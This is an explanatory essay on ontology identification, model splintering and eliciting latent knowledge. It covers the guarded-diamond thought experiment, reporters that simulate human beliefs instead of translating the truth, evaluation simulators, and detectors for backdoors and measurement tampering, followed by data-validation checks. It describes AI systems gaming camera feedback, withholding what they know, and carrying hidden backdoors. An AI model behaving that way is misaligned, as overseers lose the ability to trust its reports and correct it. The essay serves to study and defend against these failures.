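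The agent could also ask its programmers whenever a goal becomes ambiguous. Arbital describes this as preferable to having the agent aim at a mixture of all the possible meanings, but the agent has to know who its programmers are. If its old model described them as things made of carbon atoms, a change in its model of physics makes "programmer" as unclear as "diamond". Identifying them by a particular webcam would avoid this, but then the agent would depend on whatever that webcam showed.

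A critic who commented below the article thought the whole problem came from the choice of example. Diamond is so easy to define, the critic argued, that people are tempted to write the definition into the agent's model by hand, which everyone agrees would fail for more complicated goals. An agent that had learned from experience what a programmer is could, in the critic's view, use the same method to recognise one after a change of physics. The critic still accepted that getting an agent to pursue things in the world is a real problem.

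The objection is convincing against hand-written definitions but weaker against the strawberry example, where the agent learns from experience and may still learn the wrong thing.

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argued that the term "ontology identification problem" covers several problems of varying difficulty. Some changes make a model more or less detailed, as when atoms turn out to have parts. Others keep the same level of detail but change the context, as when pointing a finger is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. Pärnpuu also wrote that ontology identification was not yet a practical problem, because programmers either designed an agent's model themselves or controlled how it learned. That is less reassuring now that the most capable systems learn their own representations, which people can only partly interpret.

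### When one old concept becomes several

The goal in the four-place corridor had two meanings that were equivalent until the corridor grew. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of change model splintering. A splintered concept worked in an old model but has several reasonable, conflicting translations in a more detailed one.

Suppose a robot counts ripe tomatoes and its model includes only their colour. Every red tomato it has encountered was soft, and every green one was hard. The robot then gets a new model that also includes softness, and a new variety arrives that is green and soft when ripe. The goals "count the red ones" and "count the soft ones" give the same total for the old tomatoes, but only the second includes the new variety.

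In Armstrong's notation, a map *q* takes each situation *e*\* in the new model to the less detailed situation it refines. A new reward *R*\* is an acceptable version of the old reward *R* if

*R*\*(*e*\*) = *R*(*q*(*e*\*))

wherever *q* applies. This has the same form as *U*∘φ, except that *q* covers only part of the new model. Elsewhere, the equation leaves the new reward open. Armstrong suggests that an agent should become more cautious, or ask people for feedback, when the acceptable versions disagree.

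This would give an agent a reason to stop at a useful moment. AIXI has no such moment, because it adjusts the probabilities of its programs after every observation and treats a change of physics like any other adjustment.

However, one can always construct an acceptable version that disagrees with the others. For example, "Count the red tomatoes, except the next one" also fits all the old data. Armstrong therefore considers only simple, natural versions, but how simple they must be is a matter of judgement.

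An agent can also go wrong without any change to its model. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs may sort them by colour, and it will then misjudge a white cat even though it is using the same features and categories as before. A check for splintering would also miss the corridor's double swap, where a single translation fits perfectly but is wrong.

### Goals about things people never observe

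In the diamond example, the designers at least know what they want. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that people's goals are hard to hand over to an AI because those goals depend on people's own models of the world. People care about things they infer but do not observe, which statisticians call latent variables. For example, you might want people you will never meet to be happy, not just want to believe that they are.

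An AI that helps you may make bad predictions if it uses your model of the world, but a better model may not include the things you care about. For example, if someone wants the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy, their goal refers to nothing in a model without ghosts.

Asking people to rank outcomes does not solve this. Suppose an AI shows you pictures of possible worlds and asks you to rank them. You rank a world low if its pictures include news reports of mass graves, but you don't notice the killings in worlds where no reporter found the graves. The AI could conclude that you want such killings kept out of the news.

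A review published below Wentworth's essay called the question important but not very new, since de Blanc had asked it about a single agent that changes its own model. The reviewer proposed starting from a loose basic model that defines the reward *r*. The agent may consider any more detailed model that comes with a map ι (iota) interpreting that model's states in terms of the basic one. The reward is then *r*∘ι, which again has the form of de Blanc's *U*∘φ. The agent therefore always has a translation, but the basic model can't change, so it must be loose enough to fit whatever the agent discovers. The reviewer left open what happens when two hypotheses predict the same observations, as in the corridor with the double swap.

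A person may want to make their ancestors' ghosts happy. Some alignment researchers doubt that this goal poses a serious difficulty, because if there are no ghosts, nobody needs to make them happy, and most of the person's other goals survive. But the person might also justify honesty and loyalty by what their ancestors would want. If they learned that ghosts don't exist, they might drop those values, find other reasons for them, or keep mentioning the ancestors as a figure of speech. These researchers think an AI should follow the revision that the person would endorse on reflection. This seems right as an aim, but the AI would have to predict a decision that the person has not made.

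### When a translation must exist

Some concepts may be safe to carry over. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's point that two theories can make identical predictions while having very different contents. They then ask when one agent can be certain that its concepts can be expressed in another agent's terms.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each has a latent variable that accounts for the whole connection between the observations, so once you know the variable, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if she could also work hers out from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone.

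For example, you can accurately estimate the temperature of a gas at equilibrium from either of two separate portions of it. Once you know the temperature, the details of one portion reveal almost nothing about the other. Bob's variable must contain any information that both portions contain, since it accounts for everything connecting them. Conversely, Bob might use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his variable, so Alice can be certain of a translation only if each determines hers.

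The result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The two batches will usually have the same majority, heads or tails, so an agent that knows only the bias can nearly always work out the majority. The theorem limits the agent's remaining uncertainty to about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin.

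The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but does not identify it. A translation that swaps the two ends of the corridor is also a function from one agent's variable to the other's. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still need to work out which words refer to which variables. The two agents must also agree about the observations, so the theorem does not cover a sensor whose symbols have changed meaning. Many things people value may not meet the theorem's conditions as neatly as temperature does.

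In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) try to use human feedback to identify the translation. In an early experiment they cite, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and approved when it seemed to grasp a ball, although sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball. If the designers had known what the viewers believed, they could have treated the approval as feedback on grasping rather than on what the hand actually did.

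Lang and Forré assume that a person values an outcome by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. Suppose a viewer gives 5 points to every video in which the hand seems both to grasp the ball and to lift it. Grasping could be worth 5 and lifting 0, or grasping 2 and lifting 3, and we can't tell which from these scores. If the viewer also gives 2 points to a video in which the hand seems only to grasp the ball, then grasping is worth 2 and lifting 3. In general, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features the environment allows can be written as a weighted sum of the combinations people believe they see.

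In practice, nobody has a list of the features a person uses. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of a large AI model instead, provided that each human feature is a weighted sum of them and that the translation fits what people believe about the videos. They present this as a preliminary proposal and have not tested it.

### How far the analogy with the incidents goes

In both the incidents and the theoretical cases, a system keeps using a formula after its terms have lost their original meaning. Moonwell's programs kept comparing debts with a price as if it were in dollars after it had become a ratio to ether, and the diamond maximiser keeps counting indivisible carbon atoms in a universe where atoms are divisible. The formula still produces a number in both cases, so nothing forces the system to stop.

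The cases differ in where the change happens and who knows the translation.

| Case | What changed | Who could translate | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | a unit in a file | anyone who knew both units | multiply by 4.45 |
| Boston hospital | codes for measurements | clinical experts with the dictionary | merge the codes |
| Kidney formula | how laboratories calculate eGFR | anyone with both formulas and the creatinine result | recalculate |
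| Google Flu Trends | what people meant by a search | nobody directly | estimate it from official figures |
| Diamond maximiser | the agent's own model | possibly nobody | unknown, and partly a choice |

For the orbiter, the hospital and the kidney formula, the change happened outside the system, and somebody had written down both the old and new conventions. The repair was easy once the right person knew about the change. Flu Trends is closer to the theoretical cases, because nobody ever wrote down what a search meant. Even there, the quantity Google wanted to estimate stayed the same, and the official count of doctor visits still measured it.

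The analogy is also imperfect when the old version is frozen. A frozen copy of another team's data goes stale but was correct to begin with, whereas an agent that keeps its old ontology keeps a false description of the world. For example, the diamond maximiser that can only describe the world in terms of indivisible atoms ends up explaining nuclear physics with an enormous imaginary computer.

The theoretical change is more like the repaired thermometer, where a controller did worse because its input had become more accurate. The new model may be better in every respect, and the goal fails only because its designers wrote it for the old one. With the thermometer, an engineer can look up the 2-degree correction and remove it, but the agent may be the only one that understands the new model, and then people also have to get it to report what it knows.

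An independent reference is also less useful for the diamond maximiser than for the corridor. In the corridor, a person at the right end can say which end it is, because that question already has a correct answer. An instrument can count the neutrons in a carbon-14 atom, but the people who asked for diamond still have to decide whether to treat the atom as carbon.

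## When the system knows the sensor is misleading and its overseers do not

A system that models the world better than its overseers do may be able to work out that a signal's meaning has changed when they can't. The overseers then need the system to tell them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train a system to do this, a problem alignment researchers usually call ELK. Latent knowledge is information that a system uses in its internal calculations but leaves out of its output.

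### The guarded diamond

In the thought experiment, an AI system runs a building that protects a diamond. The owners can watch the diamond through a camera but don't understand most of the building's machinery. The system uses a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. The owners judge predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

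The owners take a picture of the diamond to mean that the diamond is there. Suppose that under one plan a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. The picture looks the same and gets the same rating, but it now shows a fake. In the earlier notation, the link *e* between the room and the picture has changed, while the owners' way of reading the picture, *d*, has not. The orbiter's wrong unit and the hospital's new codes came from outside the system that read them. Here the system's own search may cause the change, because it ranks plans only by how the video looks. The case is therefore partly one of gaming, even if nobody designed the system to deceive.

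The predictor must account for the swap to predict reliably what the camera will show. The owners could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues thought this sensible but didn't want to rely on it, because a sufficiently complicated plan might mislead every camera, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own system.

### Two reporters that agree in training

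They proposed adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Training could produce a reporter that answers these questions in either of two ways.

A direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's model and puts it into human terms. The predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks only of "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". The translator finds the diamond's position and picks the matching phrase. De Blanc's φ was the same kind of map, matching each state of a new model with a state of the old one.

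A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor. It works out what a person would conclude from them and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Picture | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | diamond | yes | "yes" | "yes" |
| Theft in plain view | empty stand | no | "no" | "no" |
| Theft the owners can't detect | diamond | no | "no" | "yes" |

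The owners can label only situations they understand. They might let a weak AI run the building, so that any theft or interference with the camera is obvious to them. The training data then contain cases like the first two rows, where both reporters are right. The reporters would give different answers in a case like the third row, but the owners would label it "yes" and reward the reporter that is wrong.

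Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. Suppose the owners label 10,000 cases and mislabel 10 of them because they misread the picture. A human simulator that reproduces those mistakes matches all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches only 9,990, so training would favour the simulator.

### Three attempts to separate them

Christiano and colleagues tested training methods with a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for a conceivable case where it fails. They rejected a method after a single such case, however unlikely, because they wanted a method that would work for any future system. Their counterexamples therefore don't show how often a method would fail.

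One idea was to have one person run the building and try to fool another who is watching. The operator knows what happened and can label the case correctly even when the observer is wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer scores worse. But a reporter could instead imitate a tireless observer who considers every trick a person could think of. That reporter would match the operator's labels and still fail when a plan relied on something no person understands.

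The builder could also penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. If the model of human reasoning takes 1,000 pages to write down and the dictionary takes 50, the penalty favours the translator. But a more detailed predictor may need a longer dictionary, while the model of human reasoning stays the same length. If the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields, the entry for "diamond" alone might run to thousands of pages, and the penalty would favour the simulator.

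A third method compares answers across many situations. If two situations are nearly identical but a theft is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions a theft only there looks suspicious. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to look consistent under whatever checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues called their argument for the breaker's claim "very far from watertight". Keeping a false story consistent across a huge number of situations might take more computation than answering honestly. If so, a limit on computation would favour the translator.

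### A proof about feedback

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes part of the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect facts about the world, an agent's decisions and the score it receives. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the agent can observe the fact when it decides.

Their main example is an agent that answers questions about the weather. It sees a question and measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and chooses an answer, *D*. Whether the sun was shining, *Y*, affects the measurements, but neither the agent nor its developers observe it directly, so the developers can't base the score on it. Instead, an evaluator makes a best guess, *E*, from the available evidence, and the agent scores 1 if *D* = *E* and 0 otherwise.

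An answer is truthful if *D* = *Y*. It is honest if the agent's own model gives it the highest probability:

*P*ₐ(*Y* = *D* | what the agent observes) ≥ *P*ₐ(*Y* = *y* | what the agent observes) for every possible value *y*,

where *P*ₐ is the probability according to the agent's model. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken call gives an honest answer that isn't truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honest and truthful answers coincide once an agent is capable enough and has enough information. Rewarding true answers therefore seems a sensible way to train for honesty.

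The difficulty is what the agent does in new situations. Compare two goals it might learn:

- Score 1 for the answer most likely to be true, given what the agent observes.
- Score 1 for the answer the evaluator would give.

If the evaluator never errs, the same answers are best under both goals during training, so an agent with the second goal can perform perfectly. Whenever the evaluator would later be wrong, that agent gives the same wrong answer. Friedl and colleagues call this agent an evaluation simulator, which generalises the human simulator to evaluators that need not be people.

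Their main theorem covers an evaluator that is perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. A second theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can predict, every agent that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator.

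The word "impossibility" suggests more than the main theorem proves. The theorem rules out a guarantee of getting an honest agent but gives no probabilities, so an honest agent could still be by far the most likely result. It also follows fairly directly from the assumption of indifference, since a method that can't tell two agents apart may produce either. The theorem is useful because it shows that a solution must favour the honest agent on some basis other than its answers in training. A penalty on complexity is meant to do this, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, although the counterexample about the growing dictionary still applies. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on the agent's internal workings.

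The proof also assumes that the agent has noticed any change in its surroundings. Formally, it models the agent as a rule that assigns a way of answering to every possible change. In one version of the weather example, the wind gauge jams at "no wind" and the agent learns of this. If the developers check its answers against another weather station, the agent does best to ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements. If they check its answers against the jammed gauge, it does best to answer "no wind", however sure it is that the wind is blowing.

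An agent can therefore notice a change of meaning without reporting it. The agent in the corridor had no way to notice the double swap, whereas the weather agent has the information but its training may give it no reason to pass it on. Because Kraishan measured noticing by what agents wrote, an agent that failed to notice and one that noticed but did not report it would have looked the same.

### Questions about things the agent's model lacks

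Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly names one of those variables. They leave differing ontologies to future work. Their definition of honesty needs a variable *Y* in the agent's model, and they ask what an honest answer would mean if nothing in the model corresponded to the question. The diamond maximiser would face this problem if it were asked about indivisible atoms after adopting nuclear physics.

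The theorem therefore cannot be used to test whether such an agent is honest. It does show that agreeing on the variables would not be enough, because the evaluation simulator can arise even when every question has a clear meaning to both sides.

Christiano and colleagues considered only questions with a clear answer, such as whether somebody has removed the diamond from the room. Differing ontologies were still an obstacle to one of their most ambitious proposals, in which people would adopt whatever model predicted the videos best and use it to label the training data. The best model might not include the concepts "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could label what the camera showed, but not what had happened in the room.

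### Detecting an unusual reason

Overseers might not need a full translation if a program could detect that the picture of the diamond was produced in an unusual way. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes finding the normal explanation for a model's output on trusted examples, then checking whether that explanation also accounts for its output on a new example.

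One of its examples uses a grid of cells in which small patterns called gliders travel diagonally. Two sensors each watch one cell. In the training data, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider passing both has caused it. Later, two separate gliders happen to set off the sensors 200 steps apart, so the readings are the same but the usual explanation no longer applies. To automatically check whether the usual explanation applies, researchers would need a precise definition of "explanation", which the Alignment Research Center did not yet have.

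*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets as an early set of tests. Each dataset pairs texts with several measurements of whether something is true. In the trusted examples, the measurements always match the truth. In the others, all the measurements are sometimes positive when the truth is negative. The detector must find these cases without seeing the true answers for them in training.

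In one dataset, for example, the question is whether a short program is correct, and the measurements are test results. A program that should add two numbers instead doubles the first. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, because doubling the first number gives the correct sum when the two numbers are equal.

One of their detectors learned to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed, because whatever caused the disagreement might also be present when all the measurements were wrong. It performed best on a dataset of stories about an AI with a profit target, but was far from perfect. On the dataset of programs, none of the techniques came close to a classifier trained on the true answers, and simple baselines did better than more elaborate ones.

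In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt named a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named one like "Bob". Detectors learned from the models' internal activity on easy questions with Alice-like names, then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names. The table gives the best AUROC that any detector achieved for each task, where guessing scores 0.5.

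| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Choosing the best detector after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is, but even then no detector worked across all models and tasks. The population questions were also unusually hard because the correct answers unintentionally changed from "true" in the easy examples to "false" in the hard ones.

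The detectors often worked even when Alice and Bob would have given the same answer. With Mistral, one detector scored 0.84 on those questions and 0.81 on questions where the answers differed. This suggests it was responding to something other than the answer, as a detector of unusual reasons should. But it may have recognised the type of character instead of the faulty reasoning. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the original two names with a larger set, detection got worse on many tasks.

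### Newer detection results

The most successful recent method doesn't look for unusual internal activity at all. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to a model's weights. After each change, they record the loss, which measures how badly the model now fits a given answer. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. For a new input *x*, for which the original model gave the answer *ŷ*, the basic score is

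score(*x*) = average over trusted examples *z* of corr(loss on *z*, loss on *x* with answer *ŷ*),

where the correlation is taken across the changed versions of the model. A low score signals an unusual mechanism. Suppose four changes alter the loss on a trusted example by 1, −1, 2 and −2. If they alter the loss on a new input by 2, −2, 4 and −4, the correlation is 1. If they alter it by 2, 2, −1 and −1, the correlation is 0, and the new input looks suspicious.

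Keenan and colleagues tested this on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input has a certain feature. The table shows AUROC for Gemma 2, a small language model, compared with the best of four detectors that use internal activity.

| Backdoor | Best detector using internal activity | New method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase sets it off | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| The model infers the user's job from a biography | 0.76 | 0.98 |
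| Trained to look normal internally | 0.91 | 1.00 |

On image models, the new method had an average effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit. These ratings are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best result. In the models tested, 5% of the training images carried the backdoor. When only 0.1% did, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

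These results are much stronger than the earlier ones, but a backdoor is only a stand-in for a system that knows its camera is misleading. Someone adds the backdoor on purpose, and it may be more separate from the model's normal workings than a naturally learned behaviour. The method also uses more computation than competing methods and needs examples in which people trust the model's reasons as well as its answers. In the vault, people would need to be sure that the diamond really was there in each trusted example.

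An unusual reason is not always a bad one. In a preliminary test, the method also separated ordinary inputs from images of a type the model had not been trained on. If the owners replaced the camera with a better one, the same detector might flag every picture, and a person would still have to find out what had changed.

*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) deals with the related problem of telling whether an odd value in ordinary data comes from a measurement error or a real change in how things work. The answer can depend on whether related variables fit the odd value. For example, if a thermometer suddenly reads −10 °C and the water pipes freeze, the room is probably cold, but if the water still runs, the thermometer is probably wrong. This reasoning could help with many changes of unit, but it starts from a value that looks odd, and the picture of the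 diamond looks normal.

### Whether shared concepts would make translation easy

The counterexample to the complexity penalty assumes that the predictor's concepts are far from human ones. If they are close, the dictionary is short and the penalty favours the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues describe optimists who expect something like this, and who therefore expect a reporter trained on easy questions to answer hard ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues were fairly hopeful themselves, and in 2021 Christiano put the chance of a solution existing even for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

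Some evidence supports the optimists. Sparse autoencoders, programs that break a language model's internal activity into separate features, have found many features that people can interpret. Lang and Forré note that this decomposition closely resembles the weighted-sum translation their theory needs. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives a more general reason to expect shared concepts, at least for quantities like temperature. On Roger and colleagues' stories, a classifier trained on the true answers was almost perfect, so a language model could learn the distinction when given the right labels.

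A model's most important concepts may still not be human ones. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that researchers could recognise some of what happened inside large language models, but a lot remained unfamiliar and might become more so as models improved. So far, interpretable features have not made unusual reasons easy to detect. In Johnston and colleagues' experiment, detectors that used sparse autoencoders on Llama averaged about 0.73, no better than one that used the raw internal activity. The autoencoders came from the model before the researchers trained it to imitate Alice and Bob, which may have made them less effective. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a more basic limit, that such methods identify active features but not the mechanisms that produce them.

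Shared concepts could also make the wrong reporter, the human simulator, easier to learn. The Alignment Research Center expected simple training to work in small artificial worlds like the grid of gliders, where it saw little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn than a direct translator. A language model trained on human text probably acquires many human concepts, but also a good model of what people believe. If the predictor already contains such a model, a human simulator doesn't need 1,000 pages to describe human reasoning. It can look up what the owners would believe as easily as a translator can look up where the diamond is, so a penalty on complexity would do little to favor the translator.

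## Which checks would have caught which change

Nobody yet knows how to train a system to report reliably that its own sensor is misleading, so people have to check signals in other ways. The right check depends on what changed, how quickly the change does damage, and whether evidence other than the changed signal can reveal the error.

The table compares the main cases. "Measure of success" means whatever people or programs used to judge whether the system was working well. A measure that also used the changed signal could hide the fault, as the thermostat's own log did. The last two rows come from tests by Kim and Kang and by Kraishan.

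| Case | What changed | How fast | Did the measure of success use the changed signal? | Independent reference | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | unit of thruster data | wrong from launch | partly | the craft's own figures | navigators had doubts; engineers found the cause after the loss |
| Knight Capital | meaning of a flag | at once | no | customers' completed orders | the stock exchange, within minutes |
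| Google Flu Trends | what a search meant | over months | no | official count, one to two weeks late | outside researchers and Google |
| Boston hospital | measurement codes | at once | no | patients' outcomes | researchers, years later |
| Kidney formula | calculation of eGFR | at once in each laboratory | yes, for an alert set at 60 | creatinine result | doctors, who had notice |
| Moonwell | currency of a price | at once | yes | exchange prices | risk manager, within four minutes |
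| GitHub rollback | default for "private" | at once | no | the repository's actual setting | the researchers |
| Agents given wrong values | one tool result | at once | partly | sometimes a repeated call | agents, in 58.8% of trials |

Every case in the table had an independent reference, unlike the corridor with the double swap, where no observation from inside could reveal the change. Usually, nobody compared the input with that reference, or they did so too late. At Moonwell, only an automatic check or a check before the launch could have protected the first borrowers.

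The next table gives a rough verdict on six kinds of check, assuming that somebody had set each one up beforehand.

| Case | Units | Range | New data against old | Second source | Known answer | Notice or contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter | yes | unlikely | no | yes | yes | no |
| Knight Capital | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Google Flu Trends | no | partly | partly | yes | no | partly |
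| Boston hospital | no | no | yes | late | yes | yes |
| Kidney formula | no | no | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Moonwell | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

### Units attached to values

A program can store each number with its unit and check the unit whenever it uses the number. If the orbiter's file had contained "1 pound-force second" instead of "1", the navigation software could have converted it to 4.45 newton-seconds.

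A unit check would have caught Moonwell's error. The calculation left out the multiplication by ether's dollar price, so the result was still in ether per cbETH, and a program that checks units would have rejected it as a dollar price.

This check depends on correct labels. If SM_FORCES had labelled its pound-force seconds as newton-seconds, the navigation software would have accepted them. The check also can't detect a change that keeps the same unit. The old and new eGFR have the same unit, as do heart rates under the Boston hospital's old and new codes. Knight's flag had no unit, but a new name for the new option would have worked in a similar way, because the eighth server would not have recognised it.

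### Plausible ranges

Range checks are easy to set up because they require only a rough idea of what values to expect, not knowledge of which unit the software uses. They work well when the change is large compared with ordinary variation. A range check would have caught the $1.12 price for cbETH, which is far outside any sensible range, but it could miss a switch between miles and kilometres in taxi data, because a trip of 8 is plausible in either unit.

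An upper limit on estimates would have caught some of Google Flu Trends' errors, but not all. A limit of 8% of doctor visits, just above the official peak of autumn 2009, would have flagged the January 2013 estimate of 10.6%. It would have missed the smaller errors of the previous winter, and it would also have flagged a correct estimate in an unusually severe epidemic.

Fixed limits go out of date. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, an account of data checks at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, give a range that moves with the data:

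average of the last seven days ± *z* × their standard deviation,

where *z* sets how strict the check is. Suppose a daily count has been 100, 102, 98, 101, 99, 100 and 100. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 1.2, so with *z* = 3 the range is 96.4 to 103.6. If a fault then cuts the count to 60, the check raises an alarm.

The next day, that 60 is one of the seven values. The average falls to 94.3, the standard deviation rises to 14, and the range widens to between 52 and 136, so a second 60 passes. A lasting change may therefore set off the alarm only once. Engineers can avoid this by keeping flagged days out of the average until someone has explained them.

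### Comparing new data with old

Statistical checks compare a batch of new values with an earlier batch. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues at Google (2019) argued that data errors can cancel out any gains from a better algorithm. Their system checks each record against a schema, for example to confirm that an age is not negative, and measures how much each field's distribution has changed. Engineers can mark in the schema that an integer is a category code, which records part of its meaning.

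*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tests how quickly such comparisons detect a change. One method it evaluates, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and calculates how likely a gap of that size would be by chance. Suppose 70% of taxi trips had a recorded distance of 5 or less before the switch from miles to kilometres. After the switch, only 50% do, because 5 kilometres is just 3.1 miles. The gap at that value is 20 percentage points.

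The researchers altered images, for example by adding noise or rotating them, and ran the tests on samples of different sizes. The table shows how often the best method for this type of test detected the change.

| Size of the change | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

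A detected change isn't always harmful. The tests also detected a difference between the original training and test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training images leaned slightly further to the right. This difference was statistically clear but had no practical effect on the classifier. Rabanser and colleagues needed the correct labels for at least some of the new images to tell harmful changes from harmless ones.

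A comparison of this kind would have worked in the Boston hospital but not with the orbiter, because there had never been a correct batch of thruster files to compare with. Knight's flag went from never being set to being set often, but its programmers intended that change.

### Why some changes need outcome data

Swapping the taxi data's codes for card and cash is the hardest case for a statistical check, because it changes P(Y|X) but not P(X).

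A test that uses only the inputs raises an alarm for certain batches of inputs and not for others. If P(X) is unchanged and the riders arrive in the same way, every possible batch is as likely as it was before. So

P(alarm | codes swapped) = P(alarm | nothing changed).

The test raises an alarm no more often than it would if nothing had changed. More data or a better test can't improve this as long as the test uses only the inputs.

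*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) found the same thing in about 590,000 payment records from a fraud dataset. The study introduced several kinds of drift and monitored for them without using the outcomes. The monitoring detected every case where the inputs changed, but none where only P(Y|X) changed.

The swap is easy to find if you have data on outcomes. Among 20 riders coded 1, you would now expect two large tips instead of twelve. If the codes still had their old meanings, the chance of seeing two or fewer would be about 1 in 200,000.

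Checking predictions for errors means waiting for the outcomes. A taxi rider tips within minutes, but a bank may learn that a payment was fraudulent only weeks later. Until then, the bank can compare new inputs with old ones but cannot tell whether its predictions have got worse.

### Separating a change in the world from a change in the record

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the damage before outcomes arrive. In one example, a music service predicts which customers will cancel, and recorded listening drops sharply. Customers may really be listening less, so more of them will cancel. Or the program that combines customer and listening records may have failed to match some customers and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case their risk of cancelling has not changed.

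The recorded data can look the same in both cases. Earlier methods for estimating a model's performance each assume one explanation. Leest and colleagues tested how well two of these methods estimate the model's F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged customers who cancel with the share of cancelling customers the model flags. The table shows the average error in the estimated score.

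| What really changed | Assuming no change in the score | Assuming customers changed | Assuming records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the customers' activity became zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was right. When the assumption was wrong, the estimate was worse than simply reporting the old score.

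Their own method starts with old records whose outcomes are known. It damages them in the same way as the new ones, so if 60% of the new records have lost the customer's age, it removes the age from 60% of the old ones. It then gives each old record the weight

*P*(*A*) in the new data / *P*(*A*) in the old data,

where *A* stands for fields the fault did not affect. For example, if the share of German customers has risen from 50% to 75%, each old German record counts 1.5 times. Engineers run the model on these altered records and score it against the known outcomes. To estimate what a repair is worth, they run the test again without that fault.

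The researchers introduced faults into real datasets. Some of the faults changed category codes or scales, as a change of convention would. For these faults, assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an average error in the estimated accuracy of 13.5 percentage points in the music data and 8.6 in a set of loans. The method reduced these errors to 3.3 and 1.4 points, though it was not the best on every measure.

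In a twelve-week example with the music data, one of five faults changed the unit of some money fields. Outcomes took 37 days to arrive. In week 9, the method correctly picked the unit change as the most valuable fault to repair, but underestimated the benefit. In week 6, a fault that had damaged many customer records mattered little. The method missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate almost doubled for an unknown reason.

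For most of the experiments, the researchers assumed that engineers already knew which faults had occurred, but finding that out is the hard part when a change is silent. They suggest storing the original input beside the value calculated from it. If payment method 17 used to produce "card" and now produces "cash", the conversion has changed, regardless of what riders are doing. A hospital could store creatinine, age, sex and recorded race beside each eGFR. If the same combination starts to give a different result, the laboratory has changed its formula. This checks the convention directly, so a change in the mix of patients can't cause a false alarm.

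### Agreement between independent sources

A second source would have helped in every case in the table, though sometimes late. At Knight, a program could have compared the number of shares the router was buying with the number customers had ordered. On the eighth server, the two totals would have diverged as soon as the first order was complete.

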